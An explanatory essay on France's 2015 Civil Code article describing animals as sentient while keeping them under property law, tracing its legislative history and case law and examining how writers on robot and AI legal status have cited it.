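# France's 2015 law on animal sentience as a model for the legal status of AI

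## What does Article 515-14 say, and how did it come about?

The French parliament added Article 515-14 to the Civil Code, which dates from 1804 and governs private law on persons, property, inheritance and contracts, by a law of 16 February 2015. The article describes animals as living beings endowed with sentience but keeps them under the rules on property, so people can still buy, sell and inherit them. Some lawyers who write about robots and artificial intelligence (AI) cite this combination as proof that an AI system could hold a legal status between a thing and a person, or as a template for one. Others cite it as a warning. Both groups make assumptions about what French deputies did in 2014 and 2015, and the parliamentary record is detailed enough to check them.

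### The two sentences

*LOI no 2015-177 du 16 février 2015* (2015), published in the Journal officiel, France's official gazette, gives the article's final wording: "Les animaux sont des êtres vivants doués de sensibilité ..." In English, animals are living beings endowed with sentience, the capacity to feel. Subject to the laws that protect them, they come under the property regime.

The disagreement over Article 515-14 involves French civil law's division of the world into persons and things, which lawyers call the *summa divisio*. A legal person can hold rights and duties, and both human beings and companies are legal persons. Everything else is a thing, which someone can own, sell or seize for a debt. The Code usually calls things in this role *biens*, or goods.

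Goods in turn are either movable, like a chair, or immovable, like a field. The Code treats some objects that can be moved but serve a piece of land, such as a plough on a farm, as "immovables by destination", which keeps them together with the land.

Article 515-14 separates an animal's legal classification, which is what the law says it is, from its regime, which is the set of rules that apply to it. The property regime is the set of rules on owning, selling, leasing, inheriting and seizing goods. Classification normally determines the regime. A chair is a movable, for example, so the rules on movables apply to it. In Article 515-14, the first sentence describes what animals are, and the second covers which rules apply to them. The article does not state whether animals are goods. The German civil code, by contrast, states that animals are not things, then applies the rules on things to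 them by analogy.

### Animals in French law before 2014

The Civil Code of 1804 classed animals as goods, without qualification. Article 528 classed as movable all bodies that can pass from one place to another, and the drafters gave animals as their example of bodies that move by themselves. Colette Capdevielle, the deputy who reported on the 2015 law for the National Assembly's law committee, quotes the old wording in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (2014). Under Article 524, animals that a landowner had placed on the land to work it were immovables by destination. *La reforma del estatuto jurídico civil de los animales*, by the French lawyer Lelanchon (2018), lists these immovables, including pigeons in dovecotes, rabbits in warrens and beehives.

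Legal protection for animals developed outside the Civil Code. The Grammont law of 2 July 1850 punished people who mistreated domestic animals, but only if they did so in public. Capdevielle infers from this that the law aimed to protect public morals more than animals. A 1959 decree removed the requirement that the mistreatment be public, and a 1963 law created an offence of cruelty to animals.

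The word "sentient" entered French legislation with the nature protection law of 10 July 1976. Article 9 of that law, now Article L214-1 of the Rural Code, treats every animal as a sentient being ("être sensible") and requires its owner to keep it in conditions compatible with the biological needs of its species. French legislation therefore recognised animal sentience, and tied it to a duty on the owner, almost forty years before the term reached the Civil Code. According to the Fondation Droit Animal, an animal-law foundation, officials had obstructed the 1976 text, but both chambers then received it more warmly than anyone who followed the 2015 debates would expect.

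Two later reforms distinguished animals more clearly from objects. A new Penal Code, in force from March 1994, no longer classed cruelty to animals as an offence against property. Then a law of 6 January 1999 amended Article 528 of the Civil Code, which had treated animals as an example of bodies, to read "les animaux et les corps" (animals and bodies), but the article still classed animals as movables.

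### The campaign and Amendment 59

A pet charity, the Fondation 30 Millions d'Amis, pushed for the law to go further. Melvin (2014), in *Pets to no longer be seen as just 'chairs' in France*, reported that the charity's petition had drawn about 678,000 signatures and that more than twenty French intellectuals had joined the effort in October 2013. The charity's president, Reha Hutin, complained that a dog was no different from a table under the Civil Code, which was a bit unfair as a description of the Code after 1999.

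Jurists had been working on the question for longer. In 2005 Suzanne Antoine delivered a report to the justice minister that recommended a category between persons and goods. In 2008 a group of property lawyers under Hugues Périnet-Marquet, who were tidying up the law of goods, proposed an article placing animals under the regime of corporeal (tangible) things, subject to the laws that protect them. Capdevielle acknowledges that this draft inspired the second sentence of Article 515-14, which keeps animals under property law. The sentence on sentience, which campaigners celebrate, was not in the draft and has a separate origin.

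*Amendement no 59* (Glavany, Capdevielle and Untermaier, 2014) joined the two halves. Jean Glavany, a former agriculture minister, and the two other Socialist deputies filed it on 11 April 2014, to a government bill on simplifying justice procedures that until then had nothing to do with animals. Its text had one word that the final version lacks, "corporels", which made animals subject to the regime of "biens corporels" (corporeal goods) rather than "biens" (goods).

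The Assembly debated it four days later, at a late sitting that began at half past nine in the evening. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2014), the verbatim record, shows how little agreement there was about what the deputies were doing:

- Capdevielle told them that the text avoided creating an intermediate category between persons and goods and would not upset the legal order.
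- Christiane Taubira, the justice minister, supported it but called it a real innovation, because it made it possible to distinguish animals from goods.
- Glavany described it as harmonisation with the Rural and Penal Codes, "ni plus ni moins", and in the same speech as a foot in the door.
- Philippe Gosselin, for the conservative opposition, seized on the foot in the door and predicted that hunting would be next.

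Even the article's scope was unclear. When the deputy Sylviane Alaux said that the status of animals also concerned wild ones, Glavany interrupted to deny it, though the article's wording does not exclude wild animals.

The Assembly adopted Amendment 59 that night, 15 April 2014. (Capdevielle's later report gives the 16th, which is a slip; the sitting closed at midnight.)

### From "biens corporels" to "biens"

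The Senate had passed the bill at first reading before the amendment existed. On 13 May 2014, a joint committee of the two chambers failed to agree because the senators refused to let the government rewrite contract law by ordinance, an issue unrelated to animals. The bill went back to the Assembly, and on 17 September its law committee went through the animal clause again. Farmers had written in by then, and the committee's chairman, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, observed that every deputy with a rural seat had received a great deal of mail.

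Capdevielle set out four options in the report on that meeting. Parliament could make animals legal persons, perhaps on the model of companies; create an intermediate category, as Antoine had wanted; treat animals as a special class of protected goods; or recognise their sentience while expressly keeping them under the property regime. The committee chose the fourth option and explicitly ruled out personhood and the intermediate category. The report calls this choice a compromise between those who wanted a new status and those who wanted no change.

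Gosselin then proposed the opposite, an amendment recognising animals as sentient and explicitly classifying them as corporeal goods, movable or immovable. This should have been harmless if the article really changed nothing. Capdevielle opposed it as a retreat from the April text, and the committee voted it down. The deputies had now declined both to write that animals are goods and to place them in any other category. Capdevielle did not think this left a gap, and reminded Gosselin that the Civil Code has only two categories, goods and persons.

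The word "corporels" was removed at the same meeting. Cécile Untermaier reported that the phrase "biens corporels" troubled farmers most, because they thought it made the rules on animals ambiguous. Capdevielle's own reason was that the expression, though familiar to lawyers, appears nowhere in the Code. "Biens" alone would cover movables and immovables by destination, depending on the case.

The full Assembly passed the bill again that autumn. The Senate's law committee then cut the animal clause. In the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la modernisation et à la simplification* (2015), registered on 14 January, only the word "Supprimé" ("deleted") appears under the clause's heading, with no explanation. The clause survived because the Assembly has the last word when the chambers cannot agree. Opponents in the Assembly tried twice more to delete it. Gosselin, Herth and colleagues (2015), in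 *Amendement no 5*, objected that nobody had consulted the professions concerned, and Le Fur, Aubert and colleagues (2015), in *Amendement no 6*, insisted that the article would alter the legal regime of animals whatever its sponsors claimed. The Assembly rejected both amendments and gave the bill final approval on 28 January 2015, as the justice ministry confirms in its reply to Meslot (2014), in *Question N° 65458*. The Constitutional Council gave its decision on the law on 12 February, and the president signed it on 16 February.

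### The reworded articles and the place in the Code

The same law also amended the Code's older articles, either replacing "are" with "are subject to the regime of" or removing the references to animals. Otherwise, the Code would have contradicted itself by describing animals as sentient in one article and as movables in others.

| Article | Before 2015 | Since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 522 | Animals that a landowner hands to a tenant farmer for cultivation are deemed immovables; animals leased out to others are movables | They are subject to the regime of immovables, or of movables |
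| 524 | Animals and objects placed on land to serve it are immovables by destination | Objects are immovables by destination; animals are subject to the regime of immovables by destination |
| 528 | Animals and bodies that can move or be moved are movables by nature | Goods that can be moved are movables by nature |
| 533 | Horses are on the list of items that the bare word "movables" does not cover | No mention of horses |
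| 564 | Pigeons, rabbits and fish that move to another dovecote, warren or pond belong to the owner of "these objects" | They belong to the owner of "ces derniers", the latter |

None of this alters who owns what. A plough horse still goes with the farm, and a pigeon that settles in the neighbour's dovecote still becomes the neighbour's pigeon unless the neighbour lured it there. The committee took trouble to keep it so. Amendment 59 would have removed animals from Article 524 altogether, and the committee wrote them back in under the "regime" formula so that nobody could argue that farm animals had lost their old treatment. (It also restored the word "équipages", carriages, which the amendment had struck from Article 533 along with the horses. A carriage, the report notes, is not an animal.)

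The new article's position in the Code is also part of its meaning. Book I covers persons. Book II covers goods, and its Title I, which begins at Article 516, divides them into movables and immovables. Article 515-14 is still in Book II, but it comes before Title I, between the last article on persons and the classification of goods. Périnet-Marquet's group had wanted their version at Article 521, inside Title I. Capdevielle explains the earlier position as a way to mark the special status of animals "symboliquement" (symbolically).

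### What the government wanted, and who objected

In September 2014, replying to a written question from the deputy Salles (*Question écrite n° 57285*), the justice ministry said the article's purpose was to better reconcile the animal's legal classification with its "valeur affective", or emotional value, while keeping the law as it stood. Animals would be fully subject to the property regime in economic operations, including inheritance and the sale of gametes. The ministry repeated nearly all of this in April 2016, after the law was in force, in its reply to *Question N° 59030* (Dufour-Tonini, 2014). Emotional value is presumably value to the owner. That is a thin account of why sentience should matter in law, and it fits a reform that placed no new duty on anybody.

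Laurence Abeille, a Green deputy, attacked it on this ground. In the April debate she warned against a "réforme cosmétique" that would leave the treatment of animals unchanged, citing bullfighting, hunting with hounds and some forms of factory farming. She proposed adding the biological needs of each species to the article. The Assembly refused, and refused again when she tried in *Amendement no CL6* (Abeille and Coronado, 2014) and *Amendement no 1* (Abeille, Alauzet and colleagues, 2014). Capdevielle replied, fairly, that the Rural Code puts the duty on the owner, while Abeille's wording did not identify who would bear it. But Capdevielle also assured the committee that even the force-feeding of geese and ducks could continue, which supports Abeille's case. Geneviève Gaillard, a Socialist who chaired the Assembly's study group on animal protection, made the same complaint in terms of property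 law. Ownership consists of the rights to use a thing, to take its fruits and to dispose of it. Criminal law had already limited the last of these by punishing cruelty, and Amendment 59 changed none of these rights. Gaillard abstained. Abeille announced that her group would vote for the amendment anyway, as a small opening.

In an open letter to President François Hollande, the president of the main farmers' union, the FNSEA, argued that the change could call livestock farming itself into question and give animal-rights groups an opening to take farmers to court. The union had some reason to feel misled, since Hollande had told the farming press in February 2014 that he saw no need for a new status. Lelanchon finds no legal basis for the union's fear, because animals stay under the property regime and the Rural Code, which farmers deal with first, had called them sentient since 1976. That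 is right on the text alone, but Jean-Luc Warsmann, an opposition deputy, had raised a version of the worry that is harder to dismiss. He told the law committee that when Parliament changes a text, judges ask what it meant to do, and an assurance that it meant to do nothing may not settle the matter.

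## What has the article changed for animals?

French lawyers still disagree about what an animal is under the Civil Code. *Introduction au droit*, a textbook for law students, lists four possibilities: still a tangible good, no longer a good but still governed by the rules for goods, a member of a category between persons and things, or a legal person. It says the 2015 law does not establish which is correct. That is an accurate reading of the text, but the four are not equally plausible, and the courts have had more than ten years to favour one.

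### Four readings

The simplest view is that animals are still goods. In the January 2015 debate, the senator Jean-Jacques Hyest argued that an animal is property because people can sell it and rent it (Neumann 2015, *The Legal Status of Animals in the French Civil Code*). On this view, the legal rules that apply to animals determine their legal category. The justice ministry came close to saying so in its April 2016 reply to Dufour-Tonini, when it wrote that the new provisions did not change the rights and constraints of animal owners.

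Jean-Pierre Marguénaud, the law professor who did most to establish animal law as a subject in France, disagrees. The title of his 2015 article, cited in Carpentier's *La protection civile de l'animal* (2025), calls the reform a masked extraction of animals from the category of goods. The drafting gives this view some support. A legislature has no need to put goods under the rules on goods, so a sentence that does this for animals suggests that they are something else. But because the reform left every rule in place, it is hard to distinguish from one that kept animals in the category. Carpentier concludes that Parliament declined to choose, leaving animals no longer goods in form but still goods in substance.

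Bernet Kempers (2021), in *Neither persons nor things*, compares France with Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, and argues that clauses of this kind open up a category between person and thing. The claim is mostly about practice, and it is wrong as an account of what the French parliament decided, because the law committee considered an intermediate category and rejected it. In practice, a judge can treat a dog as property when someone has to pay for damage it did, and as a being with interests when a divorcing couple both want it. We would need to examine French cases to learn whether judges there do this, and whether the article is the reason.

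Marguénaud has also defended the boldest reading, that animals are already legal persons. In *Four Kinds of Nonhuman Animal Legal Personification*, Chauvet explains this reading by distinguishing a formal analysis of law, which goes by the words lawmakers use, from a substantial one, which looks for the legal reality behind them. Formally, animals are not persons, since the law does not recognise them as such. Marguénaud argued in 1998 that in substance they already were, because the law had removed essential attributes of the owner's rights. But the law often limits owners' rights without turning their property into a person. Bernet Kempers gives the example of a national monument, whose owner is strictly limited in what they can do to it. A defender of Marguénaud could answer that the rules on monuments serve the public, while the rules on cruelty serve the animal. That is a real difference,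 but a rule can protect something for its own sake without giving it a right.

### Would the wording move judges?

Marguénaud's more modest argument works under any of these readings. As Lelanchon presents it, French jurists regard the Civil Code as the most important code, and judges look to it for guidance. Before 2015, courts mostly punished cruelty to animals with very small fines and few prison terms, although the Penal Code allowed much harsher sentences. Lelanchon thinks the old Civil Code may explain this leniency. Once all the codes recognised that animals can feel, judges could be expected to take cruelty more seriously and to give animals more weight in civil cases too. In 2015, Neumann similarly predicted "more creativity and courage" from judges.

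On the day of the final vote, Jean Glavany, the reform's own sponsor, predicted "little consequence in terms of law" but a significant symbolic impact. Senator Mohamed Thani Soilihi had already gone further, arguing that a sentence declaring animals sentient does not belong in a code, because a statute lays down what is permitted or forbidden, not what is true or false. This goes a bit too far, since codes are full of definitions, which matter through the rules that use them. The weakness of the first sentence of Article 515-14 is that Parliament attached no new rule to it.

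### The dog Delgado

On 22 March 2012, a professional breeder sold a bichon frisé puppy called Delgado for €800. The dog turned out to have hereditary cataracts, and a vet priced the surgery at €1,200 an eye. Under Article L. 211-9 of the Consumer Code, as it then stood, the buyer of a defective good could choose between repair and replacement. The seller could insist on the other option if the cost of the buyer's choice was manifestly disproportionate, unless the other option was impossible. The breeder offered to replace Delgado, but the buyer wanted repair, which meant the surgery.

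The local court in Vannes sided with the buyer. It reasoned that a dog, as a living being, is unique and irreplaceable, especially a companion dog, which has no economic purpose, unlike a dairy cow. It awarded €2,400 for the operation, €195.31 for vets' bills and €1,000 for the buyer's distress. On 9 December 2015 the Cour de cassation (2015), France's highest civil court, dismissed the breeder's appeal, holding that the dog was "unique et irremplaçable" and that replacement was therefore impossible within the meaning of Article L. 211-9.

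The judges never mention Article 515-14, though Riot (2018), in *Legal Personhood of Animals (I)*, places the ruling in line with the 2015 law. The famous phrase comes from the Vannes court, which gave judgment on 28 August 2014, almost six months before the article became law. The Vannes judge may well have read about Amendment 59 that spring, but no trace of it appears in the reasoning. The buyer also won under a rule on goods, and the Cour de cassation calls Delgado the "bien vendu" (the good sold) when it holds that a professional seller is deemed to know of the defect. Genet (2017), in *El articulo 515-14 del código civil francés*, nevertheless takes the ruling as definitive confirmation that a dog is not a good. The buyer got the money for the operation within the property regime, through a generous interpretation of the word "impossible" based on her attachment to the dog.

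The ruling alarmed breeders. In May 2016 the deputy Abad, in *Question écrite n° 95601*, told the agriculture minister that they faced awards of €2,000 to €5,000 over a puppy sold for €900, and asked whether pets could be removed from the Consumer Code. The ministry declined. It approved of the ruling, which in its view confirmed that animals are living, sentient beings and ensured that a sick animal was treated, whereas replacing it might have meant putting it down.

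Five years later the government gave the breeders what they wanted in an ordinance of 29 September 2021, which removed sales of domestic animals from the consumer guarantee. According to the official *Rapport au Président de la République* (2021), the Rural Code covers these sales instead, and refers in some circumstances to the Civil Code's guarantee against hidden defects. The exclusion applies to contracts made from 1 January 2022, according to the national consumer institute (INC) guide *Garantie de conformité sur les biens*. The standard notice to pet buyers, translated on the website French Business Law, offers a price reduction to those who keep a defective animal and a full refund to those who return it.

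A reduction in an €800 price cannot pay for €2,400 of surgery. A buyer in the same position today might find another basis for damages, but the choice between repair and replacement, which the ruling depended on, no longer exists for pets. Removing animals from this category of goods probably left them worse off.

### Divorce, grief and the animal's own pain

French judges had begun to treat animals differently from other property long before 2015. In 1962 the Cour de cassation allowed compensation for grief over the death of a horse called Lunus. In 2011 a court in Versailles gave a divorcing couple's dog to the husband because his house and garden suited its needs better. Bernet Kempers describes this as the first French decision in which the animal's interest was explicitly the deciding factor. In 2014 the court of appeal in Bastia counted it in a wife's favour that she was a vet. Other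 courts rejected this approach. In 2005 the court in Besançon said that deciding the custody of an animal would be an abuse of the legislation on children.

Bernet Kempers concludes from the dates of such cases in all four countries that the new clauses have had little influence on family law, and that they are better seen as a consequence of the trend than as its cause. This casts doubt on Marguénaud's forecast. Judges who wanted to weigh an animal's interests did so before the Civil Code changed, and the jurist Fabien Marchadier could defend the Versailles decision by pointing to the owner's duties in the Rural Code.

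A claim with no other legal basis would be a better test of the article, and a case about a Brittany spaniel called Eden included one. In November 2014 a border collie called Garfield got into a neighbour's yard in the Puy-de-Dôme and mated with Eden, who was tied up there. She had seven puppies, fell ill and lost her uterus. Her owner sued Garfield's owner for €1,000 in vets' bills and €2,000 for the litters Eden could no longer have, which are ordinary claims for damage to property. The owner also asked for €2,000 for Eden's own suffering, based on Article 515-14. At the hearing in Clermont-Ferrand on 31 January 2017, the defence lawyer said that the two dogs had mated in 2013 without any problem, and called the case a bit extravagant, even ridiculous. The court reserved judgment until 14 March. Genet, writing before that date, hoped that an award would move the legal status of animals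 away from that of goods and towards that of persons.

*Pour un aggiornamento de la responsabilité civile* (Goujon-Bethan and Kassoul, 2022) reports that lower courts in France have generally refused to compensate harm suffered by the animal alone, including its pain. An owner can recover the animal's value, the cost of its treatment, and damages for grief or for distress over its injuries.

Goujon-Bethan and Kassoul think that it could, without any new legislation. Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to "autrui", another, to repair it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

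- An animal that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and French law already protects that interest through the criminal law.
- An interest that deserves protection also deserves compensation when someone harms it.
- French courts, and then Parliament, accepted compensation for purely ecological harm, so the victim need not be a person.
- Since 2015 the Code has described animals as sentient, so judges can read "another" to include them.
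- Procedural law can give chosen plaintiffs a right to sue over the harm, which avoids having to give the animal rights of its own.

The comparison with ecological harm is the strongest part of the argument. The paper also relies on Article 1240 being more recent than the 2015 law, but this point is weak because Article 1240 is the old Article 1382 with a new number and the same words. The proposal is still the most concrete use for Article 515-14 that anyone has proposed in civil law, and it depends on judges taking it up. In 2025, Carpentier still described the real reach of Article 515-14 as uncertain.

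### The laws that do the protecting

French animals get most of their protection from the statutes to which the second sentence of Article 515-14 defers. The main one, Article 521-1 of the Penal Code, punishes serious mistreatment, cruelty and abandonment. From 1999 the maximum penalty for cruelty was two years in prison and a fine of €30,000. The law of 30 November 2021 (Journal officiel, 2021) raised this to three years and €45,000, or five years and €75,000 if the animal dies.

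Neither increase depended on Article 515-14 of the Civil Code. The first came sixteen years before it, and the second came from a direct amendment to the Penal Code. Courts could also be severe under the old wording. Two people who set fire to a stray dog called Mambo in 2009 were sentenced to prison, one for six months and the other for two. Judges may have become stricter since 2015, and the article may have contributed, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the higher maximum penalties introduced in 2021.

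The 2015 reform also left bullfights and cockfights exempt from the cruelty rules in places with an unbroken tradition. Parliament had exempted bullfights in 1951 and cockfights in 1964. Lelanchon finds that the reform has no legal effect on either, or on hunting, fishing and livestock farming.

Free-living wild animals show what recognition does by itself, because very little besides the first sentence of Article 515-14 applies to them. Article 521-1 covers only domestic, tamed and captive animals, and the duty in the Rural Code falls on owners, whom wild animals do not have. Property law treats most of them as *res nullius*, things that belong to nobody. The law may protect their species, but Neumann writes that it gives them no protection as individuals, and Carpentier says much the same ten years later. A fox in a wood has legally been a living being endowed with sentience since 2015,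 but Article 521-1 still does not apply to someone who torments it. In March 2015, a month after the reform became law, the Assembly rejected an amendment from Abeille that would have changed the status of wildlife.

### "Animals are not things" in other codes

France acted later than Austria, Germany and Switzerland, which added clauses separating animals from things to their civil codes in 1988, 1990 and 2002 respectively. The four codes that Bernet Kempers compares differ in their provisions on animals and in what else each parliament changed at the same time.

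| Country | Classification | Regime | Changes made alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Animals are not things | Rules on things, with the necessary modifications | New rules on vets' bills, owners' powers and seizure for debt |
| Netherlands | Animals are not things | Rules on things, within limits set by statute, unwritten law and public morality | None in private law |
| France | Animals are living beings endowed with sentience | Property regime, subject to protective laws | Older articles reworded |
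| Belgium | Animals can feel and have biological needs; they are distinct from both objects and persons | Rules on physical objects, subject to protective laws and public order | A whole new book on property |

The German and Dutch codes state only what animals are not, while the French code states only what they are. The Belgian code states both, and its preparatory documents openly describe a third category, which makes it the boldest of the four. But it also defines goods as everything that someone can own, so Belgian animals are still goods.

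The German reform has had the most practical effect, probably because parliament did more than declare that animals are not things. It also changed the rule on damages, so that the cost of treating an injured animal is not disproportionate merely because it far exceeds the animal's value. A Munich court accepted €2,200 in treatment costs for an eight-year-old dog bought for €175. For cars, German courts allow repair costs only up to about 130% of market value. French judges can award as much for an animal as German judges, but they have no such rule to apply, so the owner depends on their discretion.

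The Dutch clause came with no such changes, and the Dutch Supreme Court said in 2018 that the clause was not meant to take animals out of property law. The attorney general in that case called it a symbolic deed of political correctness. But in 2005, before the clause existed, a Dutch court had already awarded more than €1,000 to treat a cat worth less than €50. Across these countries, the wording of the classification explains rather little about the outcomes, while specific rules and the judge's attitude explain more.

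### A non-human natural person

Some French jurists concluded that Parliament had not gone far enough. On 29 March 2018, Riot and colleagues at the University of Toulon held a conference with the Fondation 30 Millions d'Amis, the charity behind the 2013 petition, and proposed making pets legal persons. French law divides legal persons into natural persons, who are human, and artificial ones, such as companies. The Toulon group would add the "non-human natural person". This would keep the division between persons and things but count pets as persons, an option the law committee had ruled out in 2014.

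Unlike the 2015 law, the proposal includes its own legal regime. People could no longer buy a pet. They would adopt one, on the model of child adoption, and become the person "responsible" for it instead of its owner. A human would exercise the animal's rights for it, under rules borrowed from those for minors and adults under guardianship. Riot describes two versions. In one, the representative acts in the animal's name. In the other, the representative acts in the animal's interest but signs contracts in their own name. The organisers gave a draft bill to the deputy Valérie Gomez-Bassac, who promised to defend it in the Assembly.

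Riot maintains that there is no technical obstacle to personhood and that the question is essentially political. That seems right, since companies are already legal persons. It is less clear how much the status would achieve. The proposal covers only pets, which the law already treats best, and leaves farm and wild animals to later seminars. Chauvet, who favours personhood for animals, bases a warning on Marguénaud's own work, which distinguishes legal persons whose dignity the law must respect from those, such as companies, that are mere instruments for people to use. A cow could become a natural person of the second kind and still be slaughtered. Chauvet also concedes that no empirical evidence supports the hope that personhood would improve animals' lives.

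## Who has cited the reform in the debate on robots and AI, and for what?

Writers on robots and AI who cite Article 515-14 use it as proof that French law can loosen the division between persons and things, as a template for protecting machines, or as a warning. Alain Bensoussan, a Paris lawyer who founded an association for robot law, has argued since 2013 that robots should have their own legal personality. He wants a category for them between persons and things, roughly as Suzanne Antoine wanted for animals in 2005. The article looks like an obvious precedent, but he never mentions it in *Droit des robots*, an interview that the law review *Recueil Dalloz* published five months after the reform. Other writers also compare robots with animals without citing the article.

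### Companies as the precedent

Bensoussan calls his idea "personnalité robot" (robot personality). An intelligent robot would get a status matched to its abilities and social role, with rules for identifying it, tracking it and compensating the people it harms. He bases this status on the robot's freedom, arguing that a robot that can set its own rules, even within limits fixed by humans, has some freedom, however little. He admits that the concept is ahead of the technology and that its use would depend on progress in robotics and AI.

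Asked about accidents, Bensoussan would hold the supplier of the AI liable first, then the user, because the robot can learn, and then the owner. The manufacturer would still be liable for safety defects. His list does not include the robot, and everyone on it is already a legal person, so this part of his scheme would not need a new legal category.

He instead gives the company as a precedent, since it shows that the law already recognises non-human persons. He repeated the point in a 2017 magazine column, *Le droit des robots de l'I.A. et la robohumanité*, hosted by his law firm, Lexing. He wrote that robots are more than improved objects because they can make decisions, but that they are not lesser humans, since they have "ni conscience ni sensibilité" (neither consciousness nor sentience). Article 515-14 describes animals as living and sentient, so a company, which is neither, suits his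 argument much better than an animal does.

By 2020 the emphasis had changed. In an interview with Lexing (2020), Bensoussan called robots subjects of law, not objects, and based their status on responsibility, traceability and dignity. Dignity is an odd basis, since he had said three years earlier that robots feel nothing.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules for robots on 16 February 2017, two years to the day after the French law on animals. The resolution grew out of a report by MEP Mady Delvaux. Bensoussan's 2018 column in Planète Robots, *Reflexions sur la personne robot*, quotes the controversial passage, according to which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause to others.

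According to Slama's *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*, the resolution also outlined a European Union register in which each robot would have an individual number linking it to a fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the type of fund, who had paid into it, and the limits on liability for damage to property. Delvaux said the aim was to clarify a complex body of law so that victims could get compensation.

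The passage on electronic persons would protect people from the robot, but nothing in it protects the robot. Article 515-14, by contrast, describes a being that people can hurt and refers to the laws that protect it. The passage mentions neither animals nor the French Civil Code, and the electronic person most resembles a company with insurance. The two texts appear in the same arguments because both concern the legal division between persons and things.

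In April 2018 an open letter to the European Commission attacked the European Parliament's proposal to give robots legal personality. Grangeon and Françoise (2020), in *Les robots*, a collection by young researchers in Lyon, count 220 signatories, including AI experts, roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. The signatories thought that science fiction and sensational press releases had distorted the Parliament's view of what robots could do. One of their legal arguments was that a personality modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights. That is true, but the proposed status was closer to that of companies. The fear that manufacturers would use it to escape liability is more serious, because a robot can pay only what someone has put into its fund. Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues (2021), in *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for helping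 benefit-risk assessment*, note that the French parliament's office for science and technology also disagreed with the proposal. Such bodies objected mainly that it would reduce the responsibility of programmers, manufacturers and operators.

The resolution was a non-binding request to the Commission, which did not propose a status of electronic person. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

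### Proof that the law can adapt

Guegan's doctoral thesis, *L'élévation des robots à la vie juridique* (Toulouse, 2016), cites Article 515-14 repeatedly. It devotes about twenty-five pages to animals, under a heading that describes robots and animals as two "things" whose destinies cross. Guegan values the example because it shows that French law can adapt, and which qualities can make it adapt.

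Guegan starts from the two qualities that set animals apart from other things in law, being alive and being able to feel. A robot is inanimate, and because it is mechanical, nobody can credit it with biological sentience. But it may have intelligence, which Guegan suggests could be to robots what sentience is to animals. He concludes that by recognising what is particular about animals, the legislature has potentially opened the way to doing the same for robots.

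He means only robots that are "librement décisionnels" (free to decide), learning from their mistakes and choosing their own means to a goal. Their shape does not matter, so a car, a boat or a drone could qualify, but a vacuum cleaner or a toaster would not. The less freedom a robot has, the better ordinary property law fits it.

Guegan then goes through the rules that already treat animals differently from other property, as a guide to what the law might do for robots:

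- The criminal law limits what owners may do to their animals.
- A decree of 1992 protects household pets from seizure for their owner's debts.
- The Rural Code has its own rules on hidden defects in animals, since an animal can fall ill.
- The Civil Code makes the owner or user of an animal liable for damage it causes, under a separate article from the one on inanimate things.

This is the most useful part of the comparison. All of these rules are older than the 2015 reform, and the rule on damage goes back to the original Code. So the thesis shows that French law can fit the property regime to an unusual kind of thing, but the law was already doing this long before it gave animals a new description.

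Guegan treats the animal as only a stage on the way to a "robot personality". He rejects personhood on the human model for both animals and robots, and calls it dangerous. But he follows the jurist Rémy Libchaber, who holds that the law grants personality less because an entity has interests than because it has an autonomous will to pursue them. An animal has interests but lacks this kind of deliberating will. Guegan thinks a future robot might have one, and could therefore go further towards legal personality than an animal. The robot could also own assets, which would help when it is hard to tell who controlled it when it caused damage.

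Much here depends on intelligence, which Guegan admits nobody can define precisely. In 2012, before the reform, Desmoulin Canselier compared animals and machines in *Les intelligences non humaines et le droit* and found that legal personality does not rest on intelligence. That seems right, since French law treats both a newborn baby and a company that owns only a bank account as persons. Jean-René Binet, a law professor whom Slama cites, warns that if intelligence and autonomy become the main grounds for legal personality, someone may ask whether people who have less of them should keep their legal personality.

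Basing the status on intelligence instead of sentience also changes its purpose. An animal's capacity to suffer is a reason to restrain its owner, whereas a robot's ability to make unexpected decisions is a reason to settle who pays when one of those decisions goes wrong. Guegan says that if robots get a status, humans will have granted it in their own interest. His thesis therefore cites the animal reform in support of a status much closer to that of Bensoussan's company.

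### A "sentient good"

Chassang and colleagues, who work mostly in Toulouse on bioethics and computing, use the article as a conditional template. Their paper offers a grid for classifying AI systems before risk assessment. Their main, conservative position is that existing AI devices are only goods and that responsibility should stay entirely with the humans behind them.

They then discuss robots that have received honours meant for people, such as Sophia, a humanoid that Saudi Arabia declared a citizen in October 2017. They write that human-like rights for robots probably make no sense, but that rights to integrity and dignity copied from those of animals are imaginable. They add that if conscious devices exist one day, an intermediate classification based on the protection of animals, or on something like the electronic person, "could make sense". They cite Article 515-14 as the source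 for what they say about animals in France.

The grid applies this by offering three possible answers under legal qualification: good, "Sentient Good" and person. The entry for a sentient good refers to property and responsibility regimes, as does the entry for an ordinary good. This is close to the formula of the French article.

The paper overstates what the article says. It describes animals as special tangible goods under French law, although the law committee rejected an amendment that would have called them corporeal goods. It also credits animals with an enforceable right to have their dignity protected. The article grants no rights, and the laws that protect animals impose duties on people without giving animals a claim. Copying the article for conscious machines would therefore not give them such a right.

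The condition is also hard to reconcile with the paper's preceding paragraph, which says that robotic consciousness does not exist and "from a legal point of view" never could. If so, no machine could qualify as a sentient good. The paper's two models also serve different purposes, since animal protection restricts what owners may do, while the electronic person compensates victims. A conscious device might need the first, but even an unconscious one could cause the kind of damage for which the Parliament designed the second.

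### The robot dinosaur

Slama summarises an argument for protecting robots that does not depend on their being conscious, made by Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT. Darling argues that people project feelings onto robots, especially those that look or move like living things, and that the law could forbid mistreating them as it does with animals. In one workshop she asked participants to mistreat Pleo, a small robot dinosaur, and they felt uneasy or refused. Slama also relates her example of a six-legged American military robot built to clear mines. The test had to stop because the soldiers found it hard to watch the machine lose its limbs in the explosions.

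Darling's argument draws on animal law in general. She was already making it in *Le Monde* in February 2013, two years before the reform, under a headline calling for robots to have rights. Slama's summary mentions the recognition of animals as an "être sensible", but that expression comes from the Rural Code rather than Article 515-14.

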